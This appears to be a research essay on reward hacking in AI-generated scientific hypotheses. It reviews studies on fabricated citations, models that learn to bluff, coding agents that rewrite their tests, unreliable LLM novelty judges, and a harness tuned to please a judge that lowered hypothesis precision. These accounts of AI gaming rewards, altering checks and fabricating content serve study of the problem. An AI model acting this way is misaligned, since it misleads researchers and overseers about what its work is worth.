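The base-rate argument works only if novel claims tend to have a lower prior probability than familiar ones, and the strength of that tendency depends on the field. In a heavily studied field, a claim's absence from the literature is weak evidence against it. If thousands of researchers have studied a gene and nobody has reported a role for it in liver cancer, some of them may have looked, found nothing and not published. For an animal that hardly anyone has studied, the absence is very little evidence. There may be no earlier paper claiming that a newly discovered deep-sea worm uses a common muscle protein, but the claim is very probably true.

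New combinations of sound parts are another exception. A proposal to apply a reliable statistical method to a similar kind of dataset may be new and still have a good chance of working. But the connection between sound parts can still be wrong, and a longer chain has more connections that can fail. If a proposal needs five independent steps to be right and each has a probability of 0.8, all five are right only about 33% of the time. This is a further problem for the distance scores that reward extra components, because each added mechanism the proposal depends on lowers the chance that it is true.

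Even where the relation holds, it holds only on average. At a precision of 12%, about one in eight accepted novel hypotheses is true, and distance from the literature does not show which one. Rathkopf (2025), in *Hallucination, reliability, and the role of generative AI in science*, discusses a filter that discards a model's outputs in regions where its training data are sparse. On synthetic data the filter removed 95% of hallucinations. Rathkopf objects that in science an output between the known cases may be an error or a discovery, and that such a filter would remove most of the discoveries too. He prefers the approach of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, which gives each part of a structure a confidence score. A prediction can differ a lot from the training data and still score well, and according to Rathkopf high scores have agreed closely with later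 experiments. Using such scores lowers $f$ in the formula without giving up on novelty.

A claim that is probably false can still be the best one to test. Suppose a laboratory can run one experiment, and confirming a familiar hypothesis is worth 1 while confirming a novel one is worth 20. With the precision figures from the table, the expected value is 0.73 for testing the familiar hypothesis and about 2.5 for the novel one, so the laboratory should test the novel one. *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science* simulates a similar policy, in which researchers are more likely to replicate published findings that attract interest.

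This is an argument for testing unlikely claims, and it depends on someone running the tests. At 12% precision, a laboratory needs about 8 tests for each true hypothesis, and at 5% about 19. A novelty reward given before any test is the same for true and false proposals, so it doesn't train the model to get better at finding the true ones.

*Most Published Research Findings Are False—But a Little Replication Goes a Long Way* (Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens, 2007) shows that replication raises the share of claimed findings that are true. In the table's example, a novel hypothesis that passes three independent checks, each no better than the original judge, has about an even chance of being true. However, only about half of the true hypotheses pass all three. The checks also have to make their mistakes independently. Asking the same language model three times would not achieve this, because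 a model that accepts a false claim once will probably accept it again.

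## How does this differ from ordinary reward hacking and ordinary hallucination?

Hallucination is a property of a single output. Naming the gene TREG3R is a hallucination because no such gene exists, whatever led the model to name it. Reward hacking concerns how a model behaves under a reward, and showing it requires comparing two policies, such as the model before and after training. Hallucinated novelty can be both, but it is harder to detect and repair than the standard examples of either.

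### A formal definition of reward hacking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare a proxy, which is the reward that training uses, with the true reward, which measures what the designer wants. Let $J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)$ and $J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$ be the average rewards that a policy $\pi$ earns on each. The two rewards are hackable if the available policies include some $\pi$ and $\pi'$ for which

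$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

Switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ then raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. In one of their examples, the owner of a cleaning robot values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen equally but rewards the robot only for cleaning the attic. The robot scores higher for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, although the owner would rather have those two rooms clean.

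A novelty reward meets this definition easily. Suppose the designer wants hypotheses that are new and true, but the proxy gives a reward of 1 to any hypothesis without a match in the literature. In a made-up example, 40% of a model's proposals are new before training, and 10% are both new and true. After training, 90% are new but only 5% are both new and true. The average proxy reward has risen from 0.40 to 0.90, while the true reward has halved.

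But almost every proxy meets the definition. Skalse and colleagues prove that if policies may randomise freely, two rewards are hackable unless one of them is constant or both rank all policies in the same order. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues that requiring a safe proxy to be unhackable in this sense is too restrictive. Its alternative definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also uses, applies only to a proxy that is a reasonable target, meaning that it correlates with the true reward on the outputs of a reference policy. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy.

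The made-up novelty reward passes the first part of this test. The true reward requires a proposal to be new as well as true, so the two rewards have a correlation of about 0.41 on the starting model's outputs. The second part has no single answer, because two very different policies earn the maximum novelty reward of 1. One invents everything and earns a true reward of 0, which counts as hacking. The other makes a real discovery every time. The outcome depends on which policy training reaches first, and inventing is much easier than discovering.

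### Comparison with a coding agent that rewrites its tests

In a familiar kind of reward hacking, a coding agent is rewarded when its program passes a set of tests, and it edits the tests instead of repairing the program. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) classes this as environment-level exploitation, because the agent changes how its work is checked. It puts fabricated reasoning in another class, in which honest work and a shortcut receive the same score. Hallucinated novelty is closer to fabricated reasoning, because the model doesn't alter the search engine or the databases, and an invention can score the same as a real discovery.

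In the coding case, the developer specified the correct outcome before the agent started. The original tests usually still exist, so the developer can restore and rerun them. The agent's edit also leaves a trace in the files. By contrast, a proposal that invents a role in liver cancer for a real gene may read just like a careful hypothesis that happens to be wrong, and it may take months of laboratory work to show that it is false.

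A real discovery and an invented hypothesis would both be missing from the literature, so a search that finds nothing hardly helps to tell them apart. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) ran into a similar ambiguity when checking references. An automatic lookup agreed with human labels on only 46% of a sample of 50 citations, partly because it could not distinguish references that don't exist from ones its databases don't cover. A language model with web search agreed on 96%, although labeling every citation real would have agreed on 88%. A wider search can establish whether a reference exists, but not whether a new hypothesis is true.

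Researchers who study reward hacking in code can also plant a loophole in the task and count how often a model uses it. Naboulsi points out that this doesn't work for citations, because any model can write a plausible reference without a planted loophole. It wouldn't work for hypotheses either, for the same reason.

Cheating can also be hard to see in code and in other tasks with a reference answer. A program can contain the expected answers to the tests without changing the test files. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) studied models that reach correct answers to science problems by invalid routes. One problem asked for six consecutive primes with a given product, and a model estimated their size and tried candidates until one set fitted, without using the number theory that the problem was meant to test. Depending on the model, between 8.2% and 44.1% of the answers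 marked correct came from such shortcuts. The automatic detector found only 61% of the shortcuts that human experts had confirmed. The answers in these cases are at least known to be right, whereas a new hypothesis may be false even if the method looks impeccable.

### What a novelty reward adds to ordinary hallucination

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* attributes ordinary hallucination to the statistics of training and to tests that reward guessing. The version in *Nature*, by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, develops both parts. The first concerns pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model which generates statements makes errors at a rate of at least

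$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{valid}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here $\text{err}_{\text{valid}}$ is how often the model, used as a classifier, would misjudge whether a statement is valid. $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and $\delta$ measures how poorly the model's probabilities match the training data. A birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so the second term is small. $\delta$ should also be small after pretraining. Nothing about a person reveals their birthday, so a model can't judge a date it has not seen. In a simplified setting, if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training data, the model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the data contain no errors.

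The second part explains why later training doesn't remove the problem. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", so guessing can raise the score but never lower it. With a penalty of $L$ points for errors, guessing raises the expected score only if the chance of being right exceeds $L/(1+L)$, which is 75% for a 3-point penalty.

Kalai and colleagues had models answer each of 4,326 factual questions twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. This reduced GPT-5's errors but also lowered its accuracy from 0.49 to 0.42, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the change. When the question stated a 1-point penalty for errors, the same procedure raised the score from 0.18 to 0.30.

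Accuracy grading scores a false answer no lower than silence, but it scores the true answer above both, so a model that knows the answer does best by giving it. Under a novelty reward, the well-known true answer earns nothing and an invention can earn the maximum, so training rewards the model for departing from the record even where it knows what the record contains. More knowledge reduces ordinary guessing, but under a novelty reward it could also help a model avoid claims that a search would find.

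Penalising errors, the remedy for ordinary hallucination, is also hard to apply to new hypotheses, because the grader has to know which answers are wrong. Factual questions have an answer key, but for a new hypothesis someone would have to run an experiment to find the answer.

### Fabricated citations as a test case

The statistical explanation does not easily account for invented references. Kalai and colleagues note that publications tend to appear repeatedly in training data, so invented ones should be rare, yet references have been a prominent source of hallucinations. They suggest that neural networks store titles less reliably than a database would. Naboulsi tested another possible explanation, that training rewards answers that look well sourced and nobody checks whether the sources exist.

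Naboulsi pre-registered the study, publishing the hypotheses and analysis plan before querying any model. The 900 questions covered American federal case law, academic research and medicine. A third concerned well-known works, a third real but obscure works, and a third had no correct citation. Twelve open-weight checkpoints, which are saved versions of a model from different stages of training, answered every question under four prompts.

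In the first experiment, fabrication rose steeply with post-training. On questions about obscure works, the estimated share of answers with a fabricated citation rose from 4.8% to 56.7%. Naboulsi had predicted that the rise would be steepest on these questions, because the model probably can't recall the work but can easily invent one, but it was not significantly steeper there. With twelve checkpoints, the experiment had only a 73% chance of detecting the predicted effect, so Naboulsi added three more, which raised the chance to 83%. The result was still not significant, and the estimated difference was slightly in the opposite direction.

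Most of the rise also came by the end of supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. The odds of fabrication were then about 10 times those of the pretrained model, and they rose to about 17 times the pretrained odds after the next stage, which trains the model on preferences between answers. Imitation involves no reward for looking well sourced, so this timing counts against reward as the main cause, although the example answers may have taught the model to cite.

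The clearest result came from the second experiment. When the prompt asked for citations, fabrication rose from 34.2% to 73.7% of answers in models trained further after pretraining, but fell from 9.0% to 0.8% in purely pretrained models. Asking for a long answer without mentioning citations had a much smaller effect, so length alone does not explain the rise. The contrast between the two groups persisted with fifteen checkpoints, but fabrication did not fall in every pretrained model. In Qwen2.5-72B, an added model that its developers label as pretrained, it rose from 47.8% to 71.7%.

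In another experiment, Naboulsi tested whether a judge that sees only surface features would reward this behaviour. Naboulsi trained a simple preference model on features of citations such as their number and format, without any information on whether they were real. The preference model favoured the fully trained model's answer over the pretrained one's in 85.8% of pairs. When both answers had the same number of citations, this fell to 51.6%, close to chance. The preference therefore depended mainly on the number of citations and little on how plausible they looked.

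Naboulsi concludes that fake citations may be reward hacking, but that this hasn't been proven. Models that follow instructions more readily will also produce more references when asked, and if they can't check them, some will be fake even if training doesn't reward fabrication. Only an experiment that changes the reward during training could separate the two explanations. The exact fabrication rates are also uncertain, because only about 78% of the citations that the language model flagged as fabricated actually were, and one person supplied all the human labels.

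### When does a reward teach a model to bluff?

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, did change the reward. In one of their tasks, a model has to decide whether a short program is correct. It can answer that the program is buggy and supply an input that makes it fail, which a checker can confirm, or it can answer that the program is correct, which no finite set of tests can fully confirm. The reward is $b$ for the unverified answer and $r$ for a confirmed bug. A model that bluffs by calling a buggy program correct therefore always receives $b$.

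Suppose a model that looks for the bug succeeds with probability $p$. In a group of $n$ answers to one buggy program, $k$ of which are bluffs, the expected advantages are

$$A_{\text{bluff}} = \frac{n-k}{n}(b - pr), \qquad A_{\text{attempt}} = \frac{k}{n}(pr - b)$$

Training therefore favours honest attempts when $pr/b > 1$. If attempts succeed 70% of the time and the reward for a bluff is 1, the reward for a confirmed bug has to be more than about 1.43. These formulas omit standard GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which would move the threshold.

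Bottman and Oblomkov tested the prediction on programs, logic puzzles and school mathematics, where "I don't know" earned the guaranteed reward. No run that started above the threshold ended in a collapse of honesty. Below it, the outcome depended on whether a checker verified the attempts. As a control, they used a lottery that rewarded attempts at random, with the same average reward at the start. In nine matched pairs of runs below the threshold, all nine lottery runs collapsed into bluffing. Of the nine checker runs, five stayed honest or recovered and two were undecided. A checker rewards only successful attempts, so the model gets better at them, and $p$ can rise far enough before bluffing takes over.

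The simple threshold also needs corrections. Some programs are correct, and rewarding the model for saying so makes it more likely to call buggy ones correct too. Models trained just above the threshold therefore became less honest at first, then became more honest again. A very high reward for confirmed bugs made models misjudge correct programs instead. At $pr/b = 3$, two code models recognised only 45% and 52% of correct programs as correct by the end of training. On the harder logic puzzles, it worked better to start with a high reward for verified answers and then cut it. Models trained this way stayed at least 67% honest at the lower reward ratio, while models trained at that ratio from the start fell to between 4% and 15% and recovered to at most 47%.

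The models were small, with at most 3.8 billion parameters, and every task had an exact answer. Still, the arithmetic suggests how hard it would be in science to make testable claims more rewarding than invented ones. Suppose a developer gives a reward of $b$ for a new-looking claim that nobody tests, $r$ for a testable claim that passes its test, and nothing for one that fails. If one testable hypothesis in twenty passes, $r$ has to be more than 20 times $b$ for testable claims to earn more on average. A judge whose approval is unrelated to truth would have the same effect as the lottery, because the model could not earn more from that judge by making its hypotheses truer.

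### Why no intent to deceive is required

Skalse and colleagues define reward hacking only in terms of policies and average rewards, so a model can hack a reward without aiming to mislead. Training would reinforce a high-scoring invention even if the model could not tell an invented gene from a real one.

Whether a model internally distinguishes true from false is a separate question, which researchers can study with a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity. In Naboulsi's remaining experiment, a probe trained on general true and false statements did no better than chance at separating real citations from fabricated ones. A probe trained directly on citations scored 0.886, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Naboulsi had the resources to run this experiment only on a compressed model with 8 billion parameters, and does not claim that the model knows which citations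 are fake.

Bottman and Oblomkov found a stronger signal. After honesty collapsed on the easier logic puzzles, a probe fitted before training still separated the two kinds of puzzle, with scores between 0.92 and 0.99. They call the behaviour bluffing because the model still represented the difference while giving the wrong answers. Even this does not establish intent. A probe may also find nothing comparable for a new hypothesis. A model might hold some trace of a gene name being unfamiliar, but it can't contain the result of an experiment that nobody has run.

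### Is this just a badly specified reward?

This failure is still reward hacking, even though the reward is enough to explain it. The designer wanted hypotheses that were new and true but rewarded hypotheses for being new, so the model produced what was rewarded. The owner of the cleaning robot also left out part of what they wanted, and Skalse and colleagues count that as a hackable reward.

A novelty reward is harder to fix than the rewards in ordinary reward hacking. The robot's owner can add the bedroom and the kitchen to the reward, and a developer can stop a coding agent from editing its tests. To add truth to a novelty reward, a developer has to find out whether new scientific claims are true, which is the hard part of research and the reason for wanting good hypotheses. Some checks are easy, such as looking up whether a gene or a citation exists, and Naboulsi's results are a good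 reason to run them. But the easy checks mostly compare a claim with what is already on record, so they can't settle the new claims that a novelty reward encourages.

Hallucinated novelty is hard to check, as are long-range forecasts and business strategies, whose quality may also take years to emerge. But a model rewarded for novelty can't earn a high reward by sticking to claims that are easy to check, as it can in most other tasks.

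## Can judges tell an original idea from one that only sounds original?

A judge of research ideas can misjudge whether an idea is new or fail to notice that it is false. Most studies of novelty judges measure only the first error. They also use fixed sets of ideas, so they test judges before any model has trained on the judges' scores, when judges are probably most reliable.

### Authors' questions against generated ones

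*On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) tests judges on research questions instead of complete ideas, because an expert can assess a question without working out whether a method is feasible. Its benchmark, RQ-Bench, contains 1,434 questions from 746 recent and highly cited computer science papers. Papers don't always state their questions, so language models reconstructed each one in their own words from the paper's contributions and the gaps it identifies in earlier work. Human checkers examined 50 of the questions and confirmed that the paper addresses the question in every case.

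Six language models read the earlier papers behind each question and each proposed five questions of their own. Two of the models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, also judged the questions, scoring each from 0 to 3 for originality, for addressing a gap and for non-obviousness. They first scored the questions one at a time, then scored the authors' question and a model's five side by side.

Each comparison used the highest score among the model's five questions. Suppose the authors' question gets 2 points for originality and the model's five get 1, 1, 2, 1 and 3. The model wins, although only one of its questions beats the authors'. If a judge ranked the six questions at random, without ties, one of the model's five would come first 83% of the time. A win rate above 50% therefore doesn't show that a judge prefers the model's typical question.

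The best-of-five rule can't explain why the format of the comparison mattered so much. When scoring questions one at a time, both judges gave GPT-5.5's best question more points for non-obviousness than the authors' question in 27.2% of cases. When they compared the questions side by side, the figure was 49.1%, mostly because there were fewer ties.

For 50 of the cases, two experts compared the authors' question with the best of GPT-5.5's five questions, without knowing which was which. They judged only how non-obvious the questions were.

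| Evaluator | Preferred GPT-5.5's question | Preferred the authors' question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 14% | 78% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52% | 18% | 30% |

The first expert's preference is too strong to be chance. The second chose the authors' question 28 times and GPT-5.5's 19 times, and coin tosses would give one side a lead at least that large about a quarter of the time. The experts agreed in only 60% of cases, and they would have agreed in about 49% if each had chosen at random with the same overall preferences.

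Sinhahajari and colleagues emphasise that agreement between an expert and a judge was even lower, between 22% and 40%. But chance alone would give between 19% and 36%, because the experts mostly chose one side and the judges mostly chose the other. The sample therefore provides little evidence about which individual questions are obvious. The selection may also have favoured the judges' side. If the judges' scores determined which of GPT-5.5's five questions the experts saw, the experts saw one that the judges already preferred.

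### Narrow questions can be far from the literature

The experts often described the generated questions as narrow, like a small change to one of the background papers. Sinhahajari and colleagues tested whether the generated questions were also closer to those papers in embedding space, but the authors' questions were closer than those of all six models in every comparison. With one embedding model and a single background paper, the authors' questions had an average cosine similarity of 0.61 to the paper, and GPT-5.5's had 0.59. With a second embedding model, the figures were 0.54 and 0.46.

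A reward for distance from the literature, like the one in the Shanghai experiment, would therefore have given the generated questions higher scores on average, although the experts preferred the authors' questions. The way the benchmark was built may have contributed to this, because the model that reconstructed the authors' questions worked from descriptions of gaps in the background papers and may have picked up some of their vocabulary. But a question can also be both narrow and distant from the literature, for instance if it asks about an odd detail that the background paper hardly mentions.

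When Sinhahajari and colleagues asked the judges which question was less tied to a single source, the judges chose the authors' question in 82% and 90% of the 50 cases. These verdicts matched the first expert's verdicts on non-obviousness in 72% and 76% of cases, and the researchers concluded that experts' sense of novelty correlates strongly with breadth. But random choices with the same overall preferences would match in about 66% and 71% of cases, so this evidence is weaker than it looks. The judges' verdicts matched the second expert's slightly less often than expected by chance.

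A follow-up experiment removed restrictive instructions from the prompt that generated the questions. This made Gemini 3.1 Pro's questions about as broad as the authors', but lowered its average originality score, with the same model as judge, from 2.39 to 1.90. The experts still preferred the authors' questions in 62% and 56% of 50 new cases, so greater breadth alone did not make them favor the model's questions.

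### Judges that avoid the verdict "not novel"

*Is this Idea Novel?* introduced RINoBench, a benchmark in which judges score each idea's novelty instead of comparing ideas with each other. It contains 1,381 ideas from papers submitted to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a machine learning conference, in 2022 and 2023. The reviewers' average novelty rating, converted to a scale from 1 ("not novel") to 5 ("highly innovative and novel"), serves as the correct score. The benchmark leaves out papers on which reviewers differed by more than one point. Judges see each idea with the titles and abstracts of about 25 related papers.

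None of the seven models tested correctly identified an idea as "not novel". Only 15 of the 277 ideas in the test set were in that category, so this result alone could mislead. But the models also rarely identified highly novel ideas, and they mostly gave scores of 3 or 4.

The average error was about one point. The best models had an average error of 0.93, which is worse than the 0.86 a program would get by ignoring the ideas and always answering 3. *Is this Idea Novel?* nevertheless treats an error of about one point as fairly small. The benchmark's main measure is macro-F1, which reflects how well a judge recognises each of the five scores, weighting them equally. GPT-5 did best with 17.2 out of 100, which is below the 18.5 or so expected from guessing at random among the five scores.

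Schopf, Schreieder and Aizawa (2026), in *Think-Probe-Respond*, tested six other models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, and found much the same, with a best macro-F1 of 17.1. They explain this by arguing that a model's internal activity reflects an idea's novelty more accurately than its scores do. To make use of this, they ask a model to reason about the idea using descriptions of the five categories without numbers. When the reasoning ends, a probe trained on the reviewers' scores predicts a category from the model's internal activity. The model then receives this category and writes a justification for it.

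This improved macro-F1 by an average of 22.3% over the best competing method, and most of the nine models could now identify some "not novel" ideas. But the resulting scores ranged from 20.0 to 25.2, not far above random guessing. The method also requires access to a model's internal activity, which developers of closed models don't give to outsiders.

The evidence that the models held a hidden opinion is also limited. For one small model, Gemma 3 4B, a probe scored 22.7 at the first token of the reasoning and 24.4 at the end, so much of the useful signal was available before the model had reasoned. The probe may have learned which kinds of text reviewers tend to call novel, without the model having formed a judgment about the idea.

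### How much does the wording matter?

In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026), Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues show that the mistakes of novelty judges are often unpredictable. They selected 154 ICLR 2026 submissions that were among the best rated in their areas and that reviewers had praised as original without dissent. They paired each with a poorly rated paper whose originality reviewers had disputed, or with an idea that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had generated from only the name of the research area. Six judges had to pick the more novel idea in each pair.

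One prompt said that conference reviewers had judged one of two ideas novel and the other not, and asked which was novel. A second prompt asked the same question without mentioning the reviewers. On pairs with a generated idea, leaving out the reviewers reduced GPT-5.4's accuracy by 52.6 percentage points, with ties counted as errors, and changed 55.8% of its verdicts. On pairs of human papers, it reduced GPT-5.4's accuracy by only about 7 points and Claude Opus 4.6's by about 21. A developer who tested both judges only on human papers would have chosen GPT-5.4, the less stable of the two on generated ideas.

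Sternlicht and colleagues assumed that every generated idea was less novel than the paper paired with it. A computer science professor checked 30 pairs, including 25 that a strong judge had got wrong, and agreed with the assumption every time. That is one person's opinion of a small sample, but the instability doesn't depend on it, because when a judge gives opposite verdicts on the same pair, one of the verdicts has to be wrong.

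More elaborate judges did not fix the problem. Giving judges five abstracts of related papers helped some but made little difference to others. One judge called an idea novel, then dismissed it as a mere combination after seeing separate papers on its two components. Two specialised judges did worse than the cheapest plain prompt, though they cost up to 32 times as much. One of them, the Idea Novelty Checker, searches the literature and had outperformed earlier methods in its developers' own tests.

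An author's claims of novelty may also sway a judge. In *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?*, Kousha and Thelwall (2026) studied 99,245 articles that British universities had submitted to a national research assessment. They searched the abstracts for 282 phrases such as "a novel approach" and "the first evidence", and found at least one in 17.5% of them. ChatGPT rated each article on the assessment's scale from 1 to 4, given only its title and abstract.

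Abstracts with such a phrase scored between 0.08 and 0.11 points higher for overall quality, depending on the broad field. In 30 of 34 narrower fields, the gap was larger for originality than for significance or rigour. These gaps are small, and they may reflect real differences, because researchers with original results have good reason to say so. Kousha and Thelwall had no expert scores for individual articles, only departmental averages, so they could not tell whether the phrase itself raised scores.

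Experiments that change only the wording can separate its effect from that of the idea itself, and Kousha and Thelwall describe several. In one, language models rewrote 120 ICLR submissions to make their novelty claims sound more assertive or more cautious. Assertive wording generally raised the scores from five LLM reviewers and cautious wording generally lowered them, though the size of the effect varied by reviewer. Wording therefore probably explains part of the association with ChatGPT's scores, at least for machine learning papers.

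### Do these studies contradict each other?

The judges in RINoBench give middling scores to nearly everything, and RQ-Bench's scores for single questions also cluster, although its judges seem generous towards generated questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave GPT-5.5's best questions an average of 1.98 out of 3 for non-obviousness, with a standard deviation of only 0.25, so nearly all of them got exactly 2. The authors' questions averaged 1.41 and varied much more. A judge that gives a 2 to anything competently written would produce this pattern. The judge's apparent preference for generated questions became much stronger only when it had to compare questions.

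The poor results on RINoBench are harder to reconcile with those of Sternlicht and colleagues, whose judges did fairly well on pairs of human-written papers. With the standard prompt and ties counted as half right, they were 80% to 87% accurate. But the tasks differ a good deal. RINoBench requires a judge to separate "novel" from "somewhat novel", while Sternlicht and colleagues used papers from the two ends of the ratings. Their novel papers also had high overall ratings and their less novel ones low ratings, so a judge could often choose correctly by recognising the better paper.

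Judges in RQ-Bench mostly chose the generated question, while Sternlicht and colleagues' judges, given the standard prompt, more often chose the human idea. The task probably explains most of this difference too. The RQ-Bench questions came from GPT-5.5, a newer model that had read the relevant papers and had five attempts. Sternlicht and colleagues used Sonnet 4.5, which had one attempt and no papers. They also warned their judges not to reward haphazard combinations of known methods. Without that warning, all six judges did worse on pairs with a generated idea.

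Language models don't always favour what looks new, either. In a study of 139 Austrian grant proposals that Kousha and Thelwall mention, human reviewers were more likely to fund proposals they considered novel, but ChatGPT was not. However, ChatGPT was deciding what to fund, and novelty is only one reason to fund a proposal. The studies don't establish a general bias for or against novelty, but they do show that a judge's verdict depends heavily on the scale, the competing ideas and the wording of the prompt, all of which a developer has to choose before using the verdict as a reward.

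### What did scientists think of ideas based on their own papers?

Studies usually check these judges against human experts, but most use only a few. For *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 25,139 sets of ratings from 6,749 scientists. They invited scientists who had written 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science to rate ideas based on their own papers. Language models received each paper's scientific puzzle and background, but not its hypotheses, and proposed their own. The scientists rated each idea's novelty, feasibility and probability of being true, as well as their willingness to adopt it.

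The ratings depended strongly on how much an idea resembled the scientist's own hypothesis. For each 0.1 increase in cosine similarity to that hypothesis, an idea scored about 0.34 points higher for probability and 0.23 higher for feasibility on a nine-point scale, but 0.32 lower for novelty. On average, scientists rated ideas less like their own as newer, less practical and less likely to be true, though an individual idea can score well for both novelty and probability. The base-rate argument also assumes that novel hypotheses are less likely to be true, but these ratings are scientists' expectations, not test results.

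Willingness to adopt an idea rose most with its probability rating, by 0.31 points for each extra point, compared with 0.13 for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty. Bao and colleagues interpret this as risk aversion. It could also be good judgment, because an idea that is probably false is a poor use of a laboratory's time unless the payoff would be large.

Nobody tested the ideas, so the ratings can't show which explanation is right. Scientists know their subject well, but they also have a stake in their own hypothesis. If they overestimate it, they will overestimate similar ideas and underestimate correct alternatives. Experts' ratings of an idea can also change once someone carries it out.

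Bao and colleagues also asked three LLM judges to rate the ideas that scientists had rated in the survey. The correlation with the scientists' ratings never exceeded 0.35, and the judges' scores clustered slightly above the middle of the scale, much as in RINoBench. On 5,000 pairs of ideas, every existing method they tried was close to chance at predicting which idea the scientist had found more novel. One of these methods measured an idea's embedding distance from the puzzle and its background. That distance did not predict the scientists' novelty ratings, even though they considered ideas unlike their own hypothesis more novel.

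Bao and colleagues then trained a model with 14 billion parameters on the scientists' ratings. On pairs of ideas it had not seen, the biology version picked the one rated more novel 69% of the time, and the social science version 64%. By comparison, reviewers of the same conference submissions agreed on which of two papers was better in 61% of pairs. The tasks differ, but this suggests that no judge can match human opinion very closely when humans disagree this much. A model trained on ratings also learns both the scientists' expertise and their mistakes.

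### A new idea can still be false

A judge can correctly call an idea new and still miss that it is false. Sternlicht and colleagues told judges in their standard prompt to consider only novelty and ignore feasibility, and they removed experimental results from the abstracts. In RINoBench, judges assess how an idea differs from related papers. These are sensible ways to study novelty, but a judge with a perfect score on either benchmark could still approve a proposal to target TREG3R. RQ-Bench is even further from testing truth because it uses questions, and a question can rest on a false assumption but can't itself be false. A hypothetical example is a question about why blocking TREG3R shrinks liver tumours.

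Studies of retracted papers give some evidence about the second error. Kousha and Thelwall cite a study in which ChatGPT wrote quality reports on retracted articles without mentioning the retractions or the problems behind them. In another study, other language models mostly failed to recognise high-profile retracted articles from their titles and abstracts. A retracted paper isn't necessarily false, and a model may not have seen the retraction notice. Still, somebody had already found the problem in each of these papers and made it public, which nobody has done for a new hypothesis.

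Bao and colleagues' probability ratings come closest to measuring whether anyone can spot a false idea in advance. Their trained model picked the idea that the scientist considered more probable in 67% of pairs, in both biology and social science. But this measures how well the model predicts an opinion, not the false-positive rate that the base-rate argument needs. Measuring that rate would require collecting judgments on new hypotheses and then finding out which of them are true.

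## What happens when a system is optimised against a novelty or plausibility judge?

Optimising a system against an LLM judge can raise the judge's scores without making the system's claims truer, and it can make them less true. Two experiments show this on tasks with known correct answers, which were not shown to the judge. In one, language models proposed hypotheses about the design of neural networks, and a judge rated their novelty and quality. In the other, a model was trained to give answers to school mathematics problems that a judge would accept as correct.

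### Hypotheses that a table can check

Yang and Shi (2026), in *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects*, avoided the wait for new experiments by asking for hypotheses about existing results. Their main source, NAS-Bench-201, is a table of how accurately 15,625 small neural networks classify images from three datasets. Each network repeats a cell with six connections, and each connection carries one of five operations, including one that removes the connection. HPOBench is a similar table for 30,000 versions of a simple network that differ in five settings, such as the number of layers.

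Each hypothesis concerns how two design choices interact. One example is that putting a 3×3 convolution (a common image filter) on connection 2 helps less in networks that lack connection 0. This is easy to guess, because connection 2 gets its input through connection 0. To check it, a program calculates how much the change alters each network's accuracy and then compares two averages:

$$d = \text{mean effect where the condition holds} - \text{mean effect elsewhere}$$

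On NAS-Bench-201, the hypothesis counts as true if $d$ has the predicted sign and a size of at least 2 percentage points on all three datasets. In the example, $d$ is −1.93, −2.73 and −2.57. The first value is 0.07 points short of the required size, so this plausible hypothesis counts as false. The format allows 1,740 hypotheses about NAS-Bench-201, of which 198 are true, and 296 about HPOBench, of which 41 are true. Random guesses would therefore have a precision of 11% on NAS-Bench-201 and 14% on HPOBench.

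### Evolving the instructions to please a judge

The hypotheses came from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, and from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In the baseline, which Yang and Shi call direct generation, a single prompt asked for ten hypotheses. The alternative was a harness, a set of prompts and steps around the model that can assign it roles, have it draft extra hypotheses and add a rule for choosing among them.

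Another copy of Opus acted as the optimiser and proposed three harnesses in each of three rounds. The best of the three replaced the current harness if it scored higher. Opus also acted as the judge that produced the scores, rating each set of ten hypotheses separately for novelty and quality, each from 1 to 10. The process selected among instructions and did not train the models' weights.

In the resulting harness, the model played a gap finder, an innovator and a critic, drafted 20 hypotheses and kept ten. The harness banned two kinds of hypothesis as too obvious to experts. In the first, the effect of a change is supposed to depend on what it replaces, for instance that replacing a weak operation helps more than replacing a strong one. In the second, a condition makes the changed part useless, as in the example about connection 2.

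Yang and Shi evolved the harness with Sonnet on NAS-Bench-201, then applied it unchanged to the other models and to HPOBench. The table compares the harness with direct generation, using 24 new runs for each. The judge's total score ranges from 2 to 20.

| Benchmark | Generator | Judge's score, direct | Judge's score, optimised | Precision, direct | Precision, optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
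| NAS-Bench-201 | Sonnet | – | – | 79% | 43% |
| NAS-Bench-201 | Opus | 8.25 | 8.88 | 87% | 28% |
| NAS-Bench-201 | GPT | 8.04 | 8.63 | 69% | 26% |
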